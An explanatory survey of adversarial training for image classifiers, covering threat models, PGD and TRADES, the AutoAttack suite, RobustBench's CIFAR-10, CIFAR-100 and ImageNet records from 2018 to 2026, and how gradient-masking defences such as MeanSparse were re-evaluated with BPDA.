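# How far adversarial training has pushed empirical robustness, and what limits it

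## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make it fail. Researchers have applied it mostly to image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Such a classifier can do very well on ordinary photographs and still give a wrong answer after a change that no viewer would notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that an image altered to mislead one network often misled others, even those with a different number of layers or trained on a different set of images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs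 and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after someone adds a faint pattern to it.

Adversarial robustness matters for security because people have a motive to get spam past a filter or malware past a scanner. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also gives reasons to study it that don't involve an attacker. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. Another is to measure how far machine vision still is from human vision. On tasks where a model beats people on ordinary inputs, an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing.

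### Threat models, budgets and datasets

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies what the model is robust against. An attacker allowed to make any change could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon, and a classifier should then answer "gibbon". Researchers therefore state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In the benchmarks discussed here, the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong answer, although other work studies targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong class. The attacker also has complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters, which is called the white-box setting. Carlini and colleagues defend that assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

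The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the maximum size of the permitted change. A colour image is stored as a list of numbers. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 of them, each between 0 and 255, and researchers usually divide these by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. Most papers measure the change to this list with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes.

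An l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5 permit quite different changes to an image. The l-infinity budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. The l2 budget, spread evenly over the same image, changes each value by only about 2.3 levels, but the attacker can instead use it all to shift one value by half its range. A change that uses the full l-infinity allowance everywhere has an l2 length of about 1.74, well over the l2 budget. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure for one does not carry over to the other.

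Most published figures come from three datasets of labelled photographs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the budgets below for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

| Dataset | Contents | l-infinity budget | l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck); 50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing | 8/255 | 0.5 |
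| CIFAR-100 | Images of the same size and number in 100 classes, so a tenth as many training images per class | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs in 1,000 classes; about 1.28 million for training, 50,000 for validation | 4/255 | none |

Croce and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that no permitted change should alter the correct label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple algorithms almost always detect images attacked at that budget. This objection matters if the attacker needs to stay hidden, but it matters less if the aim is to learn how a classifier behaves in the worst case, since detecting an attack does not correct the classifier's answer. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly,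 but argue that they are still useful because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against the less restricted ones a real attacker would try.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, for a given threat model, usually means the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget.

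### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its average loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

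Here x is an image and y its label, both drawn from the distribution 𝒟, θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss, and 𝒮 is the set of changes δ that the budget permits. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. A model that brought the whole expression close to zero would resist every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet, at least on images from 𝒟.

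Each training step takes a batch of images, searches for a damaging change to each, and then updates the parameters on the altered images with their original labels. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues used this gradient anyway and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

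It is harder to know whether the search comes near the true maximum, because the loss around an image has many separate peaks. The same group took five test images from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit set MNIST and attacked each from 100,000 random starting points. The peaks they found lay far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find images with much higher loss than theirs did. This evidence covers only a handful of images and one family of attacks, and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

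### One step of projected gradient descent

The attack in those experiments, and in most adversarial training since, is projected gradient descent (PGD). It grew out of a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

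$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest point inside it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which had become common settings for CIFAR-10.

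If one colour value of a pixel is 100 in the original image, the budget confines it to the range from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 105. The gradient indicates whether raising this value would raise or lower the loss. If it would raise the loss, the attack adds 2, giving 107. Another step in the same direction gives 109, which is out of bounds, so the projection puts the value back to 108. If the gradient's sign then flips because the other 3,071 values have changed, the next step lowers the value to 106. Ten steps of 2 levels add up to 20, more than the range's width of 16, so a value that starts at the wrong end can still reach the other.

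Under an l-infinity budget, each pixel value can change by up to the same limit, regardless of how much the others change. If the loss is approximately linear, the best attack changes every value by the full limit in whichever direction raises the loss, so it uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. An l2 budget limits the overall length of the change, and projection scales the whole change down proportionally when it exceeds that limit. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the result must also be a valid image, so a value of 252 can rise only to 255, even if the budget allows more.

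Generating training examples with a single gradient step takes much less compute than using PGD, but it is not enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on one-step examples with large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle that narrow set but showed no robustness against PGD.

### Why the training costs so much

Bartoldson and colleagues measure the computation needed for several steps in forward passes, where one forward pass turns an image into a prediction. A normal training update is equivalent to about three forward passes, because it takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients and needs about twice as much computation.

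If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, an adversarial update with ten PGD steps takes about 27 units, nine times as many as the three for an ordinary update. The attack uses about 20 of them, for ten forward passes and ten backward passes. Each of these backward passes takes only about one unit because it computes the gradient for the image and not for the parameters. One more forward pass gives the prediction on the unaltered image, and the training method compares the other predictions with this one. The update itself takes two forward passes, one each for the unaltered and altered images, and a backward pass through both, which takes about four units. Training cannot save the altered images for reuse, because the parameters change after every batch and an image altered to fool the network before an update may not fool it afterwards.

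### The TRADES loss

The training method in that count is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a simple piece of bookkeeping. A classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may get the image wrong even without an attack, or it may get the image right while a point within the budget lies across a decision boundary, where the prediction changes. Robust error is the sum of the two. TRADES gives each its own term:

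$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')) \Big]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output, a probability for each class. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises any difference between the predictions on the unaltered and attacked images, whether or not the prediction on the unaltered image is right. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ. Later work generally calls it β and, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

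In TRADES, PGD pushes the prediction away from the network's prediction on the clean image, rather than away from the correct label as in the earlier objective. At the clean image, the difference between the two predictions is zero and so is its gradient, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise before the first step to keep the attack from getting stuck. Because the second term contains no label, training can also use unlabelled images.

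Raising β buys stability with clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a small residual network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at several weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, a shade under 8/255:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, robust accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by about 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with a weight of 5.

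### Why attacks give an upper bound and proofs a lower one

All the robust accuracies above came from running an attack and counting the images the classifier still got right. Researchers want to know a stricter quantity, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, and for norm budgets it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers bound it from above and below.

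Take a test set of ten images and a classifier that gets nine of them right when nobody has touched them.

| Images | Unaltered | First attack | Stronger attack | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | right | yes |
| 5 | right | right | right | no |
| 6 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 7–9 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Score | 90% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

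Clean accuracy is 90%. After the first attack, the classifier still gets six of the ten images right, so the measured robust accuracy is 60%. A stronger attack then finds a damaging change to image 6, and the figure drops to 50%. The classifier is the same as before, but the first attack missed that change. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might succeed. Empirical robustness, the robust accuracy measured with actual attacks, is therefore an upper bound on the true value and can only fall as attacks improve.

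A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For images 1 to 4, a mathematical argument shows that no change within the budget can fool the classifier, so its certified accuracy is 40%, and no future attack can lower that figure. For image 5, nobody has found either a damaging change or a proof that none exists. The proof technique may be too crude, and a more precise one could raise the certified accuracy. The classifier's true robust accuracy is either 40% or 50%, and will remain unknown until someone breaks image 5 or proves it safe.

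With real networks, the gap between the bounds can be large. Croce and colleagues note that proofs often understate robustness considerably, especially when the network was not trained with them in mind, and that bounds from attacks are typically much tighter. RobustBench therefore ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This makes the ranking depend on how good the attacks are, because weak attacks overstate robustness. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At the same budget, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

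That network did not exhibit gradient masking, a problem Carlini and colleagues warn about. In gradient masking, a defence disturbs the gradients that attacks rely on, so PGD fails to find damaging changes to the input even though they still exist. They recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, and consider an evaluation without one to be of very limited use.

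A record for robust accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the attacks that have been tried against it. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 model with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. How accurate are the best adversarially trained models under the strongest known attacks? And what limits their robustness: the amount of data, the size and design of the networks, the training method, the benchmark itself, or some limit that no method can pass?

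## The benchmark record from 2018 to 2026

On 2 April 2026, the model that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 still led RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy is 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the oldest adversarially trained network in the ranking, which dates from 2018. The comparison is meaningful only if both models faced equally strong attacks, and researchers use AutoAttack to ensure this.

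### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD depends on settings such as the step size and the number of steps, and a researcher who chooses them badly will overstate a model's robustness. AutoAttack needs no such choices. Croce and colleagues describe it as running four attacks in a fixed order.

AutoAttack starts with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training a classifier. This attack can fail simply because the raw scores that the network converts into class probabilities are very large. The probability of the top class then rounds to 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

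AutoAttack therefore also runs the same kind of PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This loss takes the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one, and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the ratio is 2/4, and multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it.

The next attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that push the model's outputs closer to a mistake, so it can work even when the model's gradients are misleading.

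Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. In their software documentation, Croce and colleagues demonstrate the first two attacks on a 2019 CIFAR-10 model, using 50 test images. The model labels 46 of the 50 unaltered images correctly. Ordinary PGD from another software library leaves 29 of them correct, for a robust accuracy of 58%. AutoAttack's first attack breaks 19 of the 46, and the second breaks one more, leaving 26 of the 50, or 52%. Averaging the two attacks' results would hide that extra failure, even though a real attacker needs only one method that works.

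### RobustBench's entry rules and two columns

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so Croce and colleagues exclude three types of classifier on which standard attacks often fail for the wrong reasons:

- Classifiers with zero gradients. If a network first rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, a small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, and PGD gets no guidance.
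- Classifiers that use randomness. Their answer to the same image can vary from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every image before they answer. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard. They justify the rules by arguing that no standard test works reliably across the excluded types of defence, and that such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. A RobustBench record therefore applies only to deterministic networks with usable gradients.

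Submitters must describe their model in a public paper and share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without the network, but they mark its result as unverified.

RobustBench reports each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other recorded evaluation. It ranks models by the second figure. MeanSparse, for example, has a higher accuracy under AutoAttack (75.28%) than the leader, but ranks second because another attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

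AutoAttack warns that a model may need such extra attacks when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved. An attack that doesn't use gradients should normally be weaker, so its success suggests that the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing a model whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 random starts reduced it to 7.40%.

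Bartoldson's model has 73.71% in both columns. This means nobody has reported a more damaging attack, but it doesn't show how many people have tried to find one.

### The record on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues set the baseline, and Zhang and colleagues improved on it with TRADES. Most later records relied on additional training images. Carmon and colleagues used extra unlabelled photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Gowal and colleagues combined extra photographs with a much larger network in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), and Rebuffi and colleagues slightly improved on that result in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

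*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used images produced by a generative model. Peng and colleagues then changed the network's design in *Robust Principles* (2023).

In the table, WideResNet-34-10 means a residual network with 34 layers that is 10 times as wide as the basic design. The robust accuracies are the best known values from RobustBench.

| Year | Model | Architecture | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
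|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
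| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The table omits a few short-lived records, including one of 54.92% from the same 2019 conference as TRADES and one of 60.04% from 2020. The TRADES figure is for the slightly smaller budget of 0.031. RobustBench started in 2020, so the figures for 2018 and 2019 are later measurements of older models.

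The record rose by 21.83 points between 2018 and 2020, about 11 points a year, and by another 7.84 points between 2020 and 2024, about 2 points a year. It has not risen since. Gains in points naturally shrink as accuracy gets closer to 100%, but progress also slowed when measured by the percentage reduction in errors. The share of test images that the best model got wrong under attack fell from 55.96% to 34.13% in the first two years, a cut of 39%, and to 26.29% over the next four, a cut of 23%.

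Clean accuracy increased at every step after TRADES, by almost 9 points in total. Larger networks and more images improved both clean and robust accuracy, so the records did not come from moving further along the trade-off that the TRADES weight controls.

### How much the added images contribute

RobustBench's extra-data column does not count generated images, so it lists the leading model as using no extra data. But Bartoldson and colleagues trained that model with 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. Readers have to check the notes under each entry to see how robust a model can be when trained on the original photographs alone.

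The best model trained without extra photographs or generated images comes from *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024) and ranks 38th, with 58.09%. Gowal and colleagues had reached 57.14% without added images in 2020, so that record rose by less than one point in four years, while the overall record rose by almost eight.

Several groups have trained a WideResNet-70-16, which makes it possible to compare different sets of added images on a single architecture:

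| Added training images | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Gowal and colleagues | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | Rebuffi and colleagues | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| extra photographs | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million generated | *Better Diffusion Models* | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The fairest comparison is between the two results from Gowal and colleagues, because they come from the same paper. Extra photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.73 points and clean accuracy by 5.81. The other rows also differ in training method, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

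Robust accuracy depends on more than the number of added images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues trained the same architecture with 100 million generated images and reached 66.10%, more than four points below what *Better Diffusion Models* achieved with half as many. With 100 million generated images, they also trained a far smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, to 58.50% robust accuracy, slightly higher than the best network of any size trained without added images.

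Increasing network size seems to help more when there are more training images. With 1 million generated images, Rebuffi and colleagues gained 3.47 points by moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16. *LAS-AT* (2022), which used no added images, reports a gain of only 1.35 points from moving from a WideResNet-34-10 to the same larger network. The starting sizes differ a little, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a bigger network is of limited use with 50,000 photographs.

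### Leaders on the other benchmarks

Croce and colleagues' documentation also lists results for the other datasets and for l2 attacks. The last column of the table below gives the share of the leading model's correct answers that remain correct under attack.

| Benchmark | Best model up to 2020 | Leader | Leader's clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 65.87% | 73.71% (2024) | 93.68% | 79% |
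| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 80.53% | 84.97% (2023) | 95.54% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 36.88% | 42.66% (2023) | 75.22% | 57% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 38.14% | 59.68% (2023) | 78.62% | 76% |

*Better Diffusion Models* holds the records on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10 with l2 attacks, both with a WideResNet-70-16. The l2 record is the highest of the four, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes an l2 budget of 0.5 as a weaker threat than an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 record is the lowest, and under attack the leading model misclassifies over two-fifths of the images it otherwise gets right. Some re-evaluations change the results very little, as when a newer attack called MALT lowered that model's accuracy on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

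On ImageNet, most of the gain came after the rapid early progress on CIFAR-10 had ended. The best robust accuracy rose from 38.14% in 2020 to 47.60% in 2022 and 59.56% in early 2023. The current leader comes from *MIMIR* (2023), which used Swin-L, a large transformer network. It leads the Swin-L model in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) by only 0.12 points. That would be a gap of six images on a sample of 5,000, the size Croce and colleagues use in an example ImageNet evaluation.

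That table covers only models that people can download through RobustBench, so it omits the highest published ImageNet result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks and 83.9% clean accuracy for a very large vision transformer. This is 11.4 points above the previous l-infinity record under AutoAttack, according to the paper, which is consistent with the 59.56% from early 2023. The developers measured this themselves, without the independent check that RobustBench gives its entries. If the result holds up, the best ImageNet robustness is more than 11 points higher than the leaderboard shows.

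### Why the record has stood still since 2024

In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 adversarially trained models on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard and found none newer than 2024. No higher CIFAR-10 result from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared elsewhere, although one never submitted to the leaderboard would be easy to miss. The standstill could mean that adversarial training has reached a limit, that further gains cost too much, or that researchers have lost interest in the benchmark.

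Publication dates on RobustBench give clear evidence of declining interest. Of the 98 models, 25 date from 2020, 23 from 2021 and 17 from 2022, but only 4 date from 2023 and 10 from 2024, and those 10 come from just six papers. Submissions had therefore dropped well before the record stopped rising.

The maintainers may also be less active. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no change to RobustBench's code between 31 March and the end of August 2025. This alone probably does not explain the lack of new entries. Researchers submit models by opening an issue on the project's page, and only six issues of any kind were open at that time, so few submissions were waiting.

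Some researchers continued to use the benchmark to test other types of defence. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) tests a method that tries to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. It reports that, under AutoAttack, the method is generally on par with the best methods that use no extra data, and that it beats the next-best method in its comparisons by 1.67 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.84 on ImageNet. These comparisons used mid-sized networks, and the results fell short of the overall records.

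Other work from 2025 aimed to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies the sudden failures that can occur in training with single-step attacks. In its experiments, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the basic single-step attack at 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper's improved method reached 42.43% robust accuracy, slightly less than the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues.

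*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports similar work with a PreActResNet-18. Its fast method reached 22.93% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.78% for the same network with PGD training. In both projects, researchers were still working on adversarial training after 2024, partly to reduce the computation it requires.

Setting a new record takes a lot of resources. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a smaller network, a WideResNet-82-8, with 300 million generated images, and it reached 71.59%. The record model scored 2.12 points higher but has about 4.6 times as many weights, since the number of weights grows roughly with depth times the square of width.

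For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained on 5.12 billion samples at low resolution, or about 4,000 passes through the ImageNet training set, and then on another 45 million at higher resolutions. They reduced the computation needed by limiting attacks to two or three steps instead of the usual ten, but still relied on a gift from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and on computing support from the Center for AI Safety and two Google programmes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* describes adversarial training as lagging behind the rest of machine learning and still concentrating on small models and datasets such as CIFAR-10.

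The ImageNet result also suggests that a leaderboard can stall before robustness reaches a limit. The ImageNet record rose by only 0.12 points between February and December 2023, and then Wang and colleagues reported a gain of more than 11 points with a much larger training run. No one seems to have scaled up training on CIFAR-10 by a comparable amount since Bartoldson's run, so the two years without a new record are little evidence of what a larger run could achieve.

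The evidence for a limit is much stronger for models trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 photographs. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tried new losses, attack strategies, and data augmentation and filtering methods, and the best result rose from 57.14% to 58.09%. Most of those attempts date from 2021 and 2022, when submissions were still frequent, so lack of interest can't explain the small gain.

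## What stronger attacks did to claimed gains

The models that set the CIFAR-10 records have lost very little robust accuracy to attacks invented after them. Many other defences from the same years also had high scores, but those scores often collapsed under attacks designed for the particular defence, usually because of gradient masking.

### How hidden gradients inflate a score

PGD chooses each step based only on how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value. Suppose a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat once some pattern in the image becomes strong enough. If the loss rises steadily as the pattern strengthens, PGD follows the slope and finds the mistake. If a defence makes the loss flat around the original image, PGD has no slope to follow, and the evaluator counts the image as robust. But the same change to the image still causes the mistake, and an attacker could find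 it by another method.

Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the problem to several causes. A defence can use rounding or randomness, both of which RobustBench's entry rules exclude. It can also pass the image through a very long chain of computations, which makes the gradient tiny or enormous as it is computed backwards. Developers can do any of these without intending to hide the gradient.

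Test results often reveal gradient masking. Without it, many small steps should work better than one large step, and a large enough perturbation budget should reduce accuracy to zero. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack, which reuses images made to fool another network. If the transfer attack does better, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples.

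### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models the developers had chosen. Accuracy under attack was between 0% and 9% for the six and 55% for the seventh, which was tested on handwritten digits. The other two defences both used adversarial training. One of them, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, had 47% accuracy under attack.

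Two years later, Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry (2020) repeated the exercise in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, with thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. By then developers knew they should try adaptive attacks, and these papers had attempted them, but all thirteen defences were still much weaker than claimed. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences partly to illustrate different attack techniques, so their results don't show how often a typical defence fails. They do show that a developer's own adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness, since someone who has spent months building a defence has little reason to spend as long breaking it.

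One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values win, so the loss is jagged and its slope at one point is a poor guide to the surrounding area. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the network's response to many small random changes to estimate the general direction of the slope. Their attack left an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this design at only 0.16% accuracy, a result RobustBench notes beside its own entry for the defence. That entry is a different network, the one that Square Attack reduced to 7.40%.

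Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers could catch many such failures without inventing a new attack for every paper. They ran it on more than 50 published models and, for all but one, measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than ten points. Some of the results are still at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where a defence from ICCV 2019, a computer-vision conference, has 0.28% robust accuracy and one from ICLR 2020 has 0.26%. An undefended network has 0%.

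### Getting a gradient past a blocked step

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's main tool against non-differentiable defences was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence applies an operation g to the image before the network f classifies it, and the derivative of g is zero or undefined. The attacker runs the real g when computing the prediction but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If g leaves the image nearly unchanged, the stand-in can be the identity, a function that returns its input:

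$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Some defenses compress an image with JPEG before classifying it. JPEG rounds numbers, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, but the compressed image looks much like the original. The attacker therefore compresses the image, computes the network's gradient at the compressed version, applies that gradient to the uncompressed image, and repeats the process with the result. If a preprocessing step changes the image too much for this to work, the attacker can train a small network to imitate that step and take the gradient through the imitation.

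BPDA approximates only the search direction. The final test uses the unmodified model, so any image that fools it is a real adversarial example. A poor approximation can only weaken the attack, so accuracy under BPDA is still an upper bound on true robustness.

Attackers use a different method against randomised defences, called expectation over transformation. The attacker runs the model several times on the same image and averages the gradients, so the randomness partly cancels out.

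### MeanSparse and other additions to trained models

MeanSparse (2024) promised extra robustness without any further training. Its developers inserted a simple operator into networks that others had already trained adversarially. For each channel of a layer, they measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the channel takes on training images. The operator then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself:

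$$\mathrm{MS}(a)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The setting α controls the width of the blocked range. If a channel has a mean of 0.50 and the blocked range extends 0.05 on either side, a value of 0.53 becomes 0.50, while a value of 0.58 stays unchanged. The developers argued that variation near the mean contributes little to correct classification but that attackers can exploit it. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.60% when they added the operator to the model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which supports the first part of that argument.

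But inside the blocked range the operator's output is constant, so its derivative is zero. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks therefore lose part of the information they need, because the gradient doesn't show that pushing a value from 0.53 past 0.55, where the output jumps, could help. RobustBench's maintainers list a second evaluation that uses both of AutoAttack's PGD variants with BPDA. It removed the whole gain on every CIFAR model where they report it. The first two rows of the table are for CIFAR-10, and the last is from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 page.

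| Base model | Base model's AutoAttack score | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, after BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* (CIFAR-100) | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each row, the model with MeanSparse scores lower than the model without it, by 2.13 points for Peng's network and by about half a point for the other two. These results leave the claimed improvement unsupported, but they don't prove that MeanSparse does harm, because all the figures are upper bounds and a better attack could lower the base models' scores too.

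AutoAttack's automatic warning did not catch the problem with MeanSparse. RobustBench marks the k-winners-take-all network as potentially unreliable, but none of the three MeanSparse models. If a defence only partly disrupts the gradient-based attacks, they may still be stronger than Square Attack, in which case no warning appears.

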